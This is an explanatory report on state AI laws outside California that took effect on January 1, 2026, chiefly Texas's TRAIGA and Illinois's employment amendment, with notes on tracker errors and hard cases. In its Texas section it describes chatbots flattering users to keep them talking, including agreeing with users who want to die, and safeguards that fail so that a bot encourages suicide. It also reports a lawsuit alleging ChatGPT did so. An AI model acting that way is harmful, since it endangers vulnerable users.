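# State AI laws outside California that took effect on January 1, 2026

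## The laws that took effect on January 1, 2026

Several states outside California put AI laws into force on January 1, 2026. The broadest is the *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* (2025), or TRAIGA, which forbids building or using AI for a short list of harmful purposes. Illinois, which has had a law on AI in video job interviews since 2020, added broader rules on AI in hiring and other employment decisions to its Human Rights Act. Narrower laws in New Hampshire, Nevada and Oregon cover chatbots that endanger children, synthetic media in political advertising, AI-made sexual images, and software presented as a nurse. General privacy acts that cover some automated decisions also took effect in Indiana, Kentucky and Rhode Island.

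In California, Illinois and Oregon, many new laws take effect by default on the January 1 after passage, and legislatures that set their own date often choose the same day. The states did not coordinate the date, and the laws have little else in common. Readers need some legal vocabulary to tell them apart.

### From bill to enforceable law

A bill carries a number that shows where it began: HB 149 is a House bill, SB 53 a Senate bill, and AB 73 an Assembly bill, the Assembly being the lower house in Nevada and California. Once both chambers have passed it and the governor has signed it, it becomes an act and gets a second number. Illinois's HB 3773 is now the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 103-0804*. Its provisions then go into the state's permanent code, sometimes in more than one place. New Hampshire's HB 143, for instance, added a paragraph to the New Hampshire General Court's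 *Endangering Welfare of Child or Incompetent*, a section of the criminal code, and a separate section on civil liability to another chapter. (The General Court is the state's legislature.)

Companies had more time to prepare for some of these laws than for others. The Texas House first passed HB 149 in April 2025 by 146 votes to 3, the Senate passed an amended version 31 to 0, and Governor Greg Abbott signed it on June 22, leaving companies about six months. Illinois employers had well over a year, since Governor JB Pritzker signed HB 3773 in August 2024.

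Parts of a law may not be working yet on its effective date. TRAIGA requires the Texas attorney general to run a web page for consumer complaints, but the page did not have to be posted until September 1, 2026. The delay matters because the act ties its main investigative tool, the civil investigative demand, to a complaint made through that page. A civil investigative demand is an attorney general's order to hand over information before any lawsuit. The act also excuses state agencies from duties for which the legislature has appropriated no money.

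Illinois's Public Act 103-0804 requires the state's Department of Human Rights to write rules on when and how employers must tell workers about AI, but sets no deadline. The duty to tell workers began on January 1, 2026 with the rules unfinished, so employers have had to work out the details for themselves.

The attorney general, the state's chief lawyer, enforces most of these laws and can ask a court for a civil penalty (a fine without a criminal conviction) or an injunction (an order to stop). Some states first require the attorney general to give written notice and a cure period, during which the violator can fix the problem and avoid the lawsuit. The cure period is 60 days in Texas and 90 in New Hampshire. Other laws give injured people a private right of action, meaning that they can sue without waiting for the government. Nevada's AB 73 gives candidates a narrow right to sue over AI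 material that depicts them without the required disclosure, according to The Nevada Independent's *With political AI images on the rise, Nevada hopes new disclosure rule*. In Illinois, a worker first files a charge with the Department of Human Rights and may later take the case to court.

TRAIGA and the Illinois amendment also differ in what the enforcer has to prove. Under TRAIGA, discrimination is unlawful only if the person intended it, whereas the Illinois amendment's test is the effect on workers. Evidence of disparate impact, which means that a neutral practice falls more heavily on a protected group, whatever its purpose, is not enough on its own to prove a violation of TRAIGA.

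A higher government can override a lower one's laws, which is called preemption. TRAIGA preempts all city and county rules on the use of AI in Texas, and Congress can likewise preempt state laws. In his signing message, Abbott noted that a federal budget bill then pending would bar states from enforcing AI laws for ten years, and he told agencies to protect federal funding if it passed. Congress dropped that provision, but an executive order in December 2025 raised the possibility of federal preemption again, three weeks before the state laws took effect.

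### The laws outside California

The first six laws in the table were written about AI or amended to cover it. The rows below them list the three privacy acts and a small Illinois measure on college teaching.

| State | Bill | Subject | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | HB 149 (TRAIGA) | General AI regulation | Forbids AI built or used for listed purposes, such as inciting self-harm; makes government agencies disclose AI |
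| Illinois | HB 3773 | Employment | Forbids employers to use AI that has a discriminatory effect; requires notice to workers |
| New Hampshire | HB 143 | Chatbots and children | Makes it an offence for a chatbot operator knowingly to steer a child toward listed dangers |
| Nevada | AB 73 | Elections | Requires a disclosure on campaign material that contains synthetic media |
| Oregon | HB 2299 | Intimate images | Extends an existing crime to realistic digital fakes |
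| Oregon | HB 2748 | Nursing titles | Keeps AI and other nonhuman entities from using nurses' professional titles |
| Indiana | SB 5 (2023) | Consumer privacy | Lets residents opt out of some profiling |
| Kentucky | HB 15 (2024) | Consumer privacy | Lets residents opt out of some profiling |
| Rhode Island | H 7787 / S 2500 (2024) | Consumer privacy | Lets residents opt out of some profiling |
| Illinois | HB 1859 | College teaching | Bars community colleges from replacing a course's main instructor with AI |

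The privacy acts define profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person. A company that scores loan or job applicants with software may therefore be profiling them, whether or not it calls the software AI. This report includes the acts for that reason, although they are not called AI laws and cover much more than profiling.

The Texas act, Illinois's HB 3773 and the New Hampshire General Court's *House Bill 143* (2025) each give January 1, 2026 as the effective date in their closing section. The New Hampshire General Court's official docket, *HB143* (2025), lists the same date and shows that Governor Kelly Ayotte signed the bill on August 1, 2025. For Nevada, the last entry on the bill-tracking site LegiScan's page *NV AB73* (2025) lists chapter 224 and an effective date of January 1, 2026. By March, Washoe County Republicans had posted an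 AI-generated attack image on X with the disclosure required by the Nevada law in the bottom right-hand corner (The Nevadan, 2026).

Oregon's HB 2299 widened the definition of "image" in a crime that remains a Class A misdemeanor, as Dellinger (2025) explained to senators in *HB 2299 A Staff Measure Summary*. Plural (2025), another bill tracker, lists the governor's signature on May 23, 2025 and the January 1 effective date. Its summary also still includes, in brackets, the text of an earlier draft with prison terms of up to five years, or ten for a repeat offender, which legislators dropped from the final version.

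The January 1, 2026 effective date for Illinois's HB 1859 is inferred from the state's default for bills that pass before June. The law firm Steptoe's *2025 State Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2025) gives the signing date, August 15, 2025, but no effective date.

On July 31, 2026, Illinois enacted another amendment to its Human Rights Act. According to LegiScan's *IL SB3777* (2026), the amendment extends liability for discriminatory effects to employers' criteria and methods generally, whether or not they involve AI.

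### The California package

Most coverage of January 1 concerned California, whose laws are the natural comparison for the rest. SB 53 requires the largest frontier developers, companies that train models with more than a set amount of computing power, to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to publish information about their training data. SB 243 requires operators of companion chatbots, which are designed to sustain a social relationship with the user, to remind users that they are not talking to a person and to have a protocol for users at risk of suicide. AB 316 prevents a defendant who built or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously, and AB 489 prohibits AI products from being presented as licensed health professionals. SB 942, a well-known law that requires tools for detecting AI-generated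 content, was due to start on the same day, but a 2025 amendment postponed it to August 2, 2026, according to *Enacted AI Legislation*, a chart by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank.

### Errors in the published trackers

Companies and journalists often get their dates from such charts and trackers and repeat the mistakes. For example, the Future of Privacy Forum gives the August date in its entry on the amendment to SB 942 but the old January date in its entry on the original law. A reader who finds only the older entry will have a date seven months too early. WashU Law, the law school of Washington University in St. Louis, lists only the January date in its table.

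The WashU table also lists January 1, 2026 as the effective date of Nebraska's Data Privacy Act, but according to other accounts it took effect in January 2025. If the earlier date is correct, Nebraska's act does not belong with those of Indiana, Kentucky and Rhode Island, although all four cover similar matters. The table omits SB 53, SB 243 and Oregon's HB 2299, so it is not a complete list of the January laws.

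The Future of Privacy Forum gives January 1, 2027 as the effective date of California's AB 489. That looks like a mistake, since the default effective date for a California bill signed in October 2025 was January 1, 2026. Steptoe says TRAIGA was signed on June 20 in one list and June 22 in another; Abbott's message is dated June 22.

The Future of Privacy Forum makes a more consequential error in reporting that New Hampshire's HB 143 creates a private right of action. The enacted text gives the attorney general "the sole right of action." The bill's official title also mentions a private right of action, but it probably describes an earlier version. A family's lawyer could point out that other paragraphs make the operator liable to the child or parent for at least $1,000 per violation. But being liable to someone doesn't necessarily give that person the right to sue, and the sentence about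 the attorney general is hard to read as allowing private suits.

### Colorado's AI Act, which never took effect

WashU Law and the Future of Privacy Forum both show a Colorado entry dated February 1, 2026, which is the mistake most likely to mislead readers. The entry refers to Senate Bill 24-205, the Colorado AI Act of 2024, which would have required developers and users of "high-risk" AI to take reasonable care against discrimination in decisions about matters such as jobs, housing and loans. It was the most ambitious state AI law of its time, and many compliance plans grouped it with the January laws.

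In a special session in August 2025, the Colorado legislature moved the act's start date from February 1 to June 30, 2026, according to the Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *Increase Transparency for Algorithmic Systems* (2025). The same analysis shows one reason for hesitation. State agencies disagreed about which of their own systems the act covered, and the courts, which had asked for the equivalent of seven full-time staff to deal with a single system that assigns risk scores to people on probation, got half a position.

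Colorado also abandoned the June date. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that on April 27, 2026, a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement while a lawsuit went ahead. Legislators introduced a replacement, SB 26-189, on May 1. It passed the Senate 34 to 1 and the House 57 to 6, and Governor Jared Polis signed it on May 14. Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored both laws, told CBS News (2026) that the original "was pretty aggressive." The 2024 act will not take effect, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), so no company has ever had to comply with it.

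The replacement law drops the duty of care against discrimination. It instead requires notices to people affected by automated decisions and gives them a right to correct wrong data and a chance to have a human reconsider the decision. It applies to decisions made on or after January 1, 2027.

The duties that Colorado's new law places on companies start on January 1, 2027, although the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) lists May 14, 2026 as the effective date. Under section 5 of the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), only a few provisions took effect on signature, including two that order the attorney general to write rules by January 1, 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) warns that a pending lawsuit by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, could delay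 the new law as well.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on January 1, 2027. Writers often group it with the January 2026 laws because it resembles California's SB 53 and because Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, days before those laws began. It is also hard to look up because sources list it under different bill numbers. Steptoe uses A 6453B and S 6953B, the bills that the legislature first passed, while the Future of Privacy Forum and WashU Law use A 9449 and S 8828, the 2026 bills that revised it. WashU Law also lists January 1, 2027 as the start date for new Oregon and Washington laws on companion chatbots.

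## Whom and what each law covers

A legislature can limit an AI law to certain uses of the technology, to a type of product, or to models or companies of a certain size. The Texas and Illinois laws cover particular uses. New Hampshire's chatbot law and California's SB 243 each cover one type of product, while California's SB 53 applies only to developers of very large models. *The State of State AI* (Gluck, Do and Rice, 2025) sorts that year's state bills in a similar way, but groups chatbots and frontier models together as technologies. Among bills that put duties on companies, about 42% dealt with particular uses of AI and 29% with particular technologies. The technology bills passed more often, at 24% compared with 15% for the bills on uses.

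Four of these five laws define AI in nearly the same words, as a machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs. Gluck and colleagues trace this definition to the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries. New Hampshire's law does not define AI. Most of the differences in coverage therefore come from how the laws define other terms, such as "employer" and "operator."

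### Texas: almost anyone with a link to the state

The table paraphrases TRAIGA's main definitions, as the Texas Legislature enacted them.

| Term | Meaning in TRAIGA |
|---|---|
| AI system | A machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs (content, decisions, predictions or recommendations, for example) that can influence physical or virtual environments |
| Developer | A person who develops an AI system that someone sells, leases, gives away or otherwise provides in Texas |
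| Deployer | A person who deploys an AI system for use in Texas |
| Consumer | A Texas resident acting only in an individual or household context, not a commercial or employment one |
| Governmental entity | An administrative unit of the state or of a political subdivision, such as a county, that exercises governmental functions; hospital districts and institutions of higher education do not count |

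The law firm Norton Rose Fulbright (2025) expects the first definition to cover grammar checkers, recommendation algorithms and facial recognition. If so, the act applies to many companies that don't think of themselves as AI companies.

TRAIGA applies to any person who does or advertises business in Texas, produces a product or service that Texas residents use, or develops or deploys an AI system in Texas. As worded, the second condition does not require the producer to have an office in Texas or to know that Texans use the product. The act sets no minimum revenue, headcount or computing power, so it covers a student in Austin who puts a homemade chatbot online as well as Google.

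This costs most private companies little, because the act gives them few routine duties.

The definition of "consumer" leaves out people at work, and probably people applying for jobs. Most of the prohibitions apply whether or not the person affected is a consumer, so a company may not use AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully against employees or customers. But government agencies have to disclose their use of AI only to consumers. The attorney general's complaint page is also for consumers, so an employee who suspects an employer of deliberate discrimination has no clear right to use the page.

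Two prohibitions, on social scoring and on some ways of identifying people from biometric data, apply only to governmental entities, a term that excludes public universities and hospital districts. It is less clear whether these institutions are also exempt from the duty to disclose AI, because that duty applies to a "governmental agency," a term the act does not define. Norton Rose Fulbright assumes they are exempt, but a court could decide that legislators used a different word because they meant something different. Hospital districts probably have to disclose AI to patients anyway, under a separate provision for health care providers.

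Insurers and banks have exemptions, but only from the section on discrimination. That section does not apply to an insurer's insurance services if the insurer is subject to other statutes on unfair discrimination or unfair practices in insurance. The exemption also covers developers of AI systems that insurers use.

The act treats a federally insured bank as complying with the discrimination section if the bank complies with all federal and state banking laws. Under a literal reading, a bank that breaks a banking rule unrelated to discrimination loses this protection. Developers that supply banks are not covered by it.

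TRAIGA also creates exemptions from an older Texas law on biometric identifiers such as fingerprints and voiceprints. Companies may use these identifiers to train and offer AI systems without following the older law, unless someone uses the system to identify a specific individual. AI for preventing fraud or protecting security is also exempt. If a company collects voiceprints for training and later uses them for another commercial purpose, the older law's penalties apply.

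### Illinois: any employer with one worker

The Illinois law covers employers, which it defines as anyone with at least one employee in the state during 20 or more calendar weeks in either the year of the alleged violation or the year before. State and local governments and parties to public contracts are covered regardless of how many people they employ. The 20-week minimum does not apply to complaints about disability, pregnancy or sexual harassment. The definition excludes religious organizations when they hire people of a particular religion for the organization's own activities.

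The law covers decisions about recruitment, hiring, promotion, training, discipline and discharge. It also covers decisions about the "terms, privileges, or conditions of employment," a phrase broad enough to include pay and working hours.

The Illinois amendment does not say how much AI must contribute to a decision before the law applies. The Illinois Department of Human Rights proposed a standard in its draft rules on notice to workers, published in *Notice of Proposed Amendments* (2026). Under that standard, an employer uses AI whenever the AI's output "influences or facilitates" a covered decision. An employer would have had to give notice even if a manager made the final choice. Gage, Evans and colleagues explained in *Illinois Proposes Rules on AI in Employment State Law* (2026) that using AI only to design a job posting would not have counted.

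The National Law Review's *Illinois Postpones Proposed Regulations on AI in Employment* (2026) reports that the department withdrew the draft on June 2, 2026, about two weeks after publishing it. The amendment remains in force, according to Seyfarth's *Illinois Department of Human Rights Temporarily Withdraws Proposed Rules* (2026).

The withdrawal of the draft rules left open two gaps in the definitions, one of which concerns job applicants. The AI provisions protect "employees," which the Human Rights Act defines to include apprentices and applicants for apprenticeships but does not mention ordinary job applicants. An employer could argue that those applicants have no protection. That argument looks weak, because the same provisions name recruitment and hiring, and those words would have almost no effect if applicants were not covered. The draft rules would have settled the question for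 the notice requirement by including "prospective employees."

The other gap is that the AI provisions bind employers but do not mention the companies that sell hiring software. The draft rules would have treated a third party as an employer if it acted for the employer and exercised control over hiring or other covered decisions. A vendor that runs the whole screening process might have met that test, but one that only licenses software probably would not have.

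### New Hampshire and California: chatbots

New Hampshire's chatbot law covers owners and operators of online services, including AI chat programs, "the sole purpose of which" is open-ended AI communication. An app that offers only conversation with an invented character clearly fits. A general assistant that also writes software and edits photographs may not, since its operator can argue that conversation is only one of its purposes. But the grammar also allows the phrase to limit only the last item in the statute's list, "other computer application," so a prosecutor could argue that a chatbot is covered whatever else it does.

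California defines a companion chatbot by what it can do. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), it is an AI system that gives human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship over several conversations. ZwillGen's *California Takes the Lead on AI ‘Companion Chatbot’ Regulation* (2025) also highlights this focus on capability. A general assistant can meet the definition even if its maker sells it for office work, so California's law could cover a product that New Hampshire's does not.

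New Hampshire's law excludes any chat program or character that is part of a video game, film, streaming service or similar entertainment, whatever it talks about. California's SB 243 excludes a game character only if its replies are limited to the game and it cannot discuss self-harm, mental health or sexually explicit conduct. SB 243 also excludes bots that companies use only for customer service or a few other business purposes, and some voice-activated speakers.

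The word "only" could cause trouble for businesses. Crowell & Moring's *New Calif. Chatbot Bill May Make AI Assistants Into Liabilities*, written before the governor signed the bill, describes a hypothetical hotel whose chatbot concierge is so likeable that guests keep talking to it and perhaps book a longer stay. Answering questions about checkout is customer service, but keeping a lonely guest company for an hour is harder to describe that way. If the bot also remembers the guest on the next visit, it starts to look like a companion.

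SB 243 defines an operator as anyone who makes a companion chatbot platform available to a user in California. Like TRAIGA, it sets no minimum size for the companies it covers.

### SB 53: the largest models and companies

SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), has one threshold for models and another for companies. A frontier model is a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. That many operations would take 10,000 chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, about four months. A company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts training such a model.

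The count includes computing power used for later fine-tuning (further training to adapt a model). However, a frontier developer must itself have used that much computing power or intend to. A startup that fine-tunes someone else's frontier model on a few rented chips would not qualify.

Some of the act's duties apply to every frontier developer. The heavier ones, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only to large frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* warns that affiliates may include major investors, but the statutory definition covers an investor only if it controls the developer or is under common control with it.

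Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* estimates that only about five to eight companies are large enough to be covered, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The law firm Kilpatrick Townsend (2025) cites a forecast by the research group Epoch AI that about ten models will exceed the computing threshold by 2026 and that the number will grow rapidly afterward. According to Gluck and colleagues, New York's RAISE Act, as legislators first passed it, used the same computing threshold but combined it with $100 million in computing costs instead of a revenue test.

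### Four hard cases

If an employer ranks job applicants with a spreadsheet that gives ten points for a degree and two for each year of experience, the spreadsheet is probably not AI under either the Texas or the Illinois law. A person decided how to turn the inputs into a score, so the spreadsheet infers nothing. This is less certain if software worked out the point values from records of past hires. The withdrawn Illinois rules excluded spreadsheets and calculators unless an employer used them to "infer" outputs, which only repeats the statutory test.

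The definition of AI will matter less in Illinois under the July 2026 amendment, which applies whether or not an employer uses AI. An employer that avoids the word "AI" might then escape the duty to give notice but not the rule against discriminatory effects.

The Illinois amendment applies to a five-person firm that screens applicants with a purchased hiring tool if one of the five works in Illinois for 20 weeks. It forbids employers to "use" AI with a discriminatory effect, so it is no defense that another company built the tool. In Texas, the firm is probably a deployer and the vendor a developer, but each breaks the discrimination rule only if it intends to discriminate. SB 53 does not apply to the firm.

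The third case is a developer in another state that publishes an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. A Texas company downloads it and uses it for a purpose that TRAIGA forbids. The act very likely covers the developer, since Texans use its product and the act's definition of "developer" includes those who give their systems away. The developer could object that it provided nothing "in" Texas if the files were on a server elsewhere. But it may not need that objection, because a defendant is not liable under TRAIGA when another person uses its system in a prohibited way. The developer would be at risk mainly if it had a forbidden purpose of its own.

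SB 53 would apply to the same developer only if the model exceeded the computing threshold. Its definition of a frontier developer requires no connection to California, and its definition of deploying a model includes releasing one for others to copy and modify.

The Texas act's ban on social scoring does not apply to a public university that uses AI to rank applications for admission, because the university is not a governmental entity under the act. The disclosure duty probably doesn't apply either, whatever "governmental agency" means, because a tool that ranks files in the background does not interact with applicants the way an admissions chatbot would. The ban on intentional discrimination applies to any "person," which the act leaves undefined, so whether it covers a public university depends on general Texas law.

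The AI amendment would not apply to a public university in Illinois that used the same tool for admissions, since admission is not employment. It would apply if the university used AI to choose among candidates for a teaching job.

### Coverage by use or by size

The argument for covering uses is that harm often does not depend on the size of the model. Gluck and colleagues describe the underlying view that risk comes more from how people use a system than from the technology. A small résumé screener trained with far fewer than 10^26 operations can reject qualified older applicants at hundreds of companies.

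One objection to the Illinois amendment is that it burdens small firms as well as large ones. The Illinois Department of Human Rights expected its draft rules to apply to every small business in the state. It listed the cost as unknown but did not expect it to be substantial. Testing may be a bigger problem than paperwork, because a five-person firm usually cannot test a hiring tool for discriminatory effects, and the amendment does not clearly bind the vendor that could. Texas avoids much of this burden by requiring intent, but its law therefore does not protect against accidental discrimination.

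Size thresholds exempt small firms. In SB 53, California legislators wrote that they wanted to track the most advanced AI while "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier." Supporters quoted in a California Legislature analysis stressed that the affected companies spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training. Legislators raised the revenue threshold, among other changes, to address opponents' objections, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

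This approach makes sense for the dangers SB 53 addresses, such as help with building biological weapons, because legislators expect the most capable models to pose them first, but it would not work against discrimination in hiring.

Even in a law aimed at preventing disasters, a fixed computing threshold can miss dangerous models. The same legislators acknowledged that smaller companies' models might one day pose catastrophic risks and that California might then need another law. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) raises the concern that the threshold could also cover too many companies as computing gets cheaper. The $500 million revenue test would still keep the heaviest duties off small firms.

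SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year, with the first report due by January 1, 2027. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can check this. It can only recommend changes, so only the legislature can change the 10^26 figure.

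## The purposes for which Texas forbids AI

TRAIGA covers almost anyone who builds or uses AI in Texas, but its main prohibitions apply only to people who have a particular harmful purpose. Representative Giovanni Capriglione, the Republican who wrote the bill, had first proposed requiring companies to guard against unintended harm.

### From duties of care to forbidden purposes

Capriglione's 2024 draft of the *Texas Responsible AI Governance Act* regulated "high-risk" systems, those that contributed to decisions about matters such as jobs, housing, insurance and parole. It required developers, distributors and deployers to use reasonable care to protect consumers from foreseeable discrimination. Deployers also had to assign competent people to oversee each system, and to report within ten days if it had discriminated or was likely to.

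Some of the draft's bans depended only on what a system could do. One would have prohibited building AI that could infer a person's emotions without that person's express consent. Read literally, it would have covered most chatbots, because they can guess a writer's mood from a message.

Capriglione filed a milder version, HB 1709, in December 2024. The text in AGORA's *Texas Responsible AI Governance Act* (2024) kept the duty of care but counted a system as high-risk only if it weighed more heavily in a decision than any other factor. Capriglione had said that the goal was "a red state model" for others to follow. Free-market and libertarian groups still called the bill a "blue-state model that hampers innovation," according to Pluribus News' *Capriglione introduces overhauled AI bill in Texas*. MultiState's *Scaled Back AI Governance Bill Sent to Texas Governor* adds that industry found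 the requirements vague and overly broad.

On March 14, 2025, Capriglione started over with a new bill, HB 149. The table compares the two abandoned texts with HB 149 as enacted.

| | 2024 draft | HB 1709 | HB 149 as enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable care against discrimination | Required for high-risk AI | Required for high-risk AI | Not required |
| Impact assessments by deployers | Twice a year | Once a year | None |
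| Manipulation | Banned if manipulative techniques had a harmful purpose or effect | Same | Banned if aimed at self-harm, harm to others or crime |
| Social scoring | Banned for everyone | Banned for everyone | Banned for government |
| Inferring emotions without consent | Banned | Allowed | Allowed |
| Consumer's right to appeal an AI decision | Yes | Yes | No |
| Lawsuits by consumers | Allowed over banned uses | Not provided for | Ruled out |
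| Small businesses | Exempt | Exempt | Covered |

The version of HB 149 that the Texas Legislature received in March would have let consumers appeal AI decisions and would have forbidden AI that intentionally used deceptive trade practices. A House committee removed both provisions.

The March version would also have barred online services from using AI to block, demonetize or otherwise restrict users because of their political speech. Scott Babwah Brennen, who directs a technology policy center at New York University, told Pluribus News that the Supreme Court had "more or less" rejected such rules. Adam Thierer of the libertarian R Street Institute welcomed the rewrite as a whole but also had doubts about this provision. In April the House replaced the provision on the floor with one sentence about constitutional rights.

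The House passed the bill 146 to 3 on April 23. Capriglione told NY1 (2025) that it had been "a delicate balancing act" between innovation and risk. A Senate committee approved a revised version 11 to 0, and the full Senate amended it further and passed it 31 to 0 on May 23. A week later the House accepted the Senate's changes 121 to 17. It is unclear why House opposition grew from 3 votes to 17.

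### What the attorney general has to prove

The Texas Legislature's *Bill Analysis* for the House committee notes that TRAIGA creates no new crime. The attorney general would bring a civil suit and would normally have to show only that the claim is more likely true than not. But the state must also prove the defendant's intent, and the required mental state varies by section.

| Section | Who must obey | Words used | What the state must prove |
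|---|---|---|---|
| 552.052, inciting harm or crime | Anyone | "intentionally aims" | The defendant built or ran the system in a way meant to encourage self-harm, harm to others or crime |
| 552.053, social scoring | Governmental entities | "with the intent" | The entity meant to give people a social score, and one of the listed harms resulted or could have |
| 552.054, biometric identification | Governmental entities | "for the purpose of" | The entity meant to identify a specific person, and gathering the data would infringe a right |
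| 552.055, constitutional rights | Anyone | "sole intent" | The defendant wanted the system to impair federal constitutional rights and had no other aim |

The ban on discrimination in section 552.056 also uses "with the intent," and part of section 552.057, on sexual images, uses "sole intent." Only two of the four sections in the table are largely limited to government AI, although *Revised version of Texas TRAIGA passes House, heads to Senate* (2025), from the AI transparency advocacy group TCAI, describes the bill's key elements that way.

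TRAIGA does not define intent, so a court could borrow the definition in Texas's criminal code. Under that definition, people act intentionally when a result is their conscious objective or desire, and knowing that it will probably happen is not enough. The attorney general could answer that the act requires courts to read it broadly to protect people from "known and reasonably foreseeable risks." This answer seems weak, because foreseeable risk appears in the act's list of general purposes and legislators had dropped the earlier bill's duty to guard against it.

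A company rarely announces an unlawful purpose, so the state would have to prove one from design documents, internal messages, advertising and the instructions given to the model. The House committee's version directed courts to consider marketing materials or terms of use when deciding whether a defendant had the "sole intent" to produce illegal sexual images. The Senate committee's version left out that instruction. Courts may still consider such evidence, but terms of use will usually help the defendant, because most companies' terms forbid illegal uses.

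### Encouraging self-harm, violence or crime

Section 552.052 prohibits building or running AI in a way that "intentionally aims" to encourage physical self-harm, harm to others or crime. A violation can occur even if nobody is hurt. A clear example would be a bot that its maker sold as a suicide coach.

The wording is broad in other respects. Self-harm has to be physical but harm to another person does not, so the ban might cover a bot built to talk users into ruining a former partner financially. The crime that a system encourages does not have to be serious either. A chatbot that an activist group built to recruit people for an illegal sit-in would fit the section's wording, although the group could cite another provision that bars courts from reading the act in a way that adversely affects free speech.

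Suppose instead that a chatbot encourages a user to commit suicide even though its maker trained it to refuse and to suggest a crisis line. The maker has not violated the section, because it was trying to prevent that result. This is probably true even if the maker's own tests had shown that the safeguard sometimes failed in long conversations. Releasing the product anyway may be reckless, but that is different from aiming to cause the harm.

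The law is harder to apply to a company that tunes its chatbot to agree with users because agreement keeps them talking, and then learns that the chatbot also agrees with users who say they want to die. The attorney general could argue that by keeping the setting after learning this, the company accepted the consequences. The company would reply that it wanted longer conversations, not suicides. The company would probably win under the ordinary meaning of "aims."

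The wording gives the state one narrow argument against a company that meant no harm. The law applies when the "manner" of development or deployment aims at harm, whereas the March version covered systems "intentionally developed or deployed" to incite it. If a company instructs its chatbot to play a villain who urges listeners to hurt themselves, the state could argue that the manner of deployment aims at self-harm, even though the company thought of it as fiction. A court would probably still ask what the people at the company intended.

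On October 23, 2026, Texas sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, alleging among other things that ChatGPT had encouraged vulnerable people to kill themselves. Smalley (2026), in *Texas sues OpenAI for deceiving consumers about safety*, reports that the state sued under its deceptive trade practices laws and mentions no claim under TRAIGA. The state alleges that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe while its safeguards were failing. OpenAI responded that it works with experts to improve ChatGPT and reduce risks.

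Under this theory, the state does not have to prove that OpenAI wanted anyone to be harmed. *Texas AG Wields Consumer Protection Law Against Tech Cos*, by the lawyers Bracewell and Syed (2026), explains that the attorney general reads the deceptive practices law to cover misleading statements even if no consumer relied on them or suffered from them. If courts accept that reading, the state will seldom have a reason to try to prove a purpose under section 552.052, which is harder.

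### Social scoring by government

Section 552.053 prohibits governmental entities from using AI to give people a social score based on their behavior or personal characteristics. The ban applies if the score leads or may lead to bad treatment in a setting unrelated to the behavior, treatment that is unjustified or out of proportion to the behavior, or the infringement of a legal right.

This ban became stricter on government as HB 149 advanced. The March version applied only if a score led to all three harms. The House committee changed the ban to require only one of them, and extended it to scores that "may result" in harm.

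The ban on social scoring is also one of the easier bans to enforce, because officials need only intend to assign the score. A city that uses AI to rate residents on the politeness of their social media posts, and denies swimming pool passes to those with low ratings, violates the section even if its officials sincerely believe they are rewarding good neighbors.

This section applies less clearly to risk scores in criminal justice. Software that predicts whether people on probation will commit new crimes classifies them by behavior and personal characteristics, but a court might not regard the prediction as a "social score." Because a probation department uses the prediction in the setting for which it collected the information, the state would also have to show that the resulting treatment was disproportionate or infringed a right. The section does not stop private landlords and employers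 from scoring people, although HB 1709 would have.

### Biometric identification by government

Section 552.054 prohibits a governmental entity from developing or deploying AI to identify a specific person by using biometric data or gathering images from the internet or other public sources without that person's consent. The ban applies only if the gathering would infringe a right under the federal or Texas constitution or under other law.

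Suppose a city's police department collects photographs of a protest march from social media and uses AI to match the faces with names. The department is a governmental entity, and its purpose in using AI is to identify particular people who have not consented.

The part of the ban that covers biometric data probably does not help the protesters. The act's definition of biometric data excludes photographs and data generated from them, so it appears to leave out a face template computed from a picture. The state would have to rely on the part about gathering images.

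The main dispute would be over whether gathering the photographs infringed a right. The city would argue that anyone may look at public photographs, while the protesters would argue that a police list of people at a political march deters them from speaking and assembling freely. The protesters would have a stronger case if the police had chosen the march because of its message than if officers were looking for someone who had broken a window. Either way, the section forbids only what some other law already forbids. Its main effect is to add a new enforcer, the state attorney general, who may or may not want to sue a city over its treatment of protesters.

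The city would face greater legal risk if it gave each marcher a threat rating and later refused permits to those with high ratings, because that looks like social scoring. Campus police could do all of this without violating either section, because neither applies to universities. The Senate committee's version did not define "governmental entity," so the university exemption was added after the committee finished.

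### Impairing constitutional rights

Section 552.055, which replaced the ban on political viewpoint discrimination, is the hardest of the four sections to violate. It forbids anyone to develop or deploy AI with the "sole intent" that it impair rights guaranteed by the US Constitution.

One reason is that the Constitution mostly limits governments. A private platform that deletes a user's posts normally infringes no constitutional right, whatever its motive. After the Senate committee's vote, legislators made this more explicit by adding that the section does not create or expand any constitutional right. The section probably matters to private companies only when they work with a government.

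The word "sole" is the other obstacle. Suppose a company builds software for a county sheriff to monitor social media. The sheriff wants to predict the size of crowds, which is lawful, and also to find local critics so that deputies can intimidate them. The company shares both purposes. Read literally, section 552.055 does not apply, because one of the company's purposes was lawful.

The attorney general could reply that a court can disregard the crowd predictions if the company added them only as cover. The state could also argue that the component for finding critics is itself an AI system, built for a single purpose. The definition of an AI system is broad enough to allow this, but the argument would fail if one model both found critics and predicted crowds.

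A lawful second purpose would not protect a defendant under the other wordings. A company that designs a game to encourage players to shoplift violates section 552.052 even if the game's main purpose is entertainment. Nor would a city be protected if it assigned social scores partly to save money.

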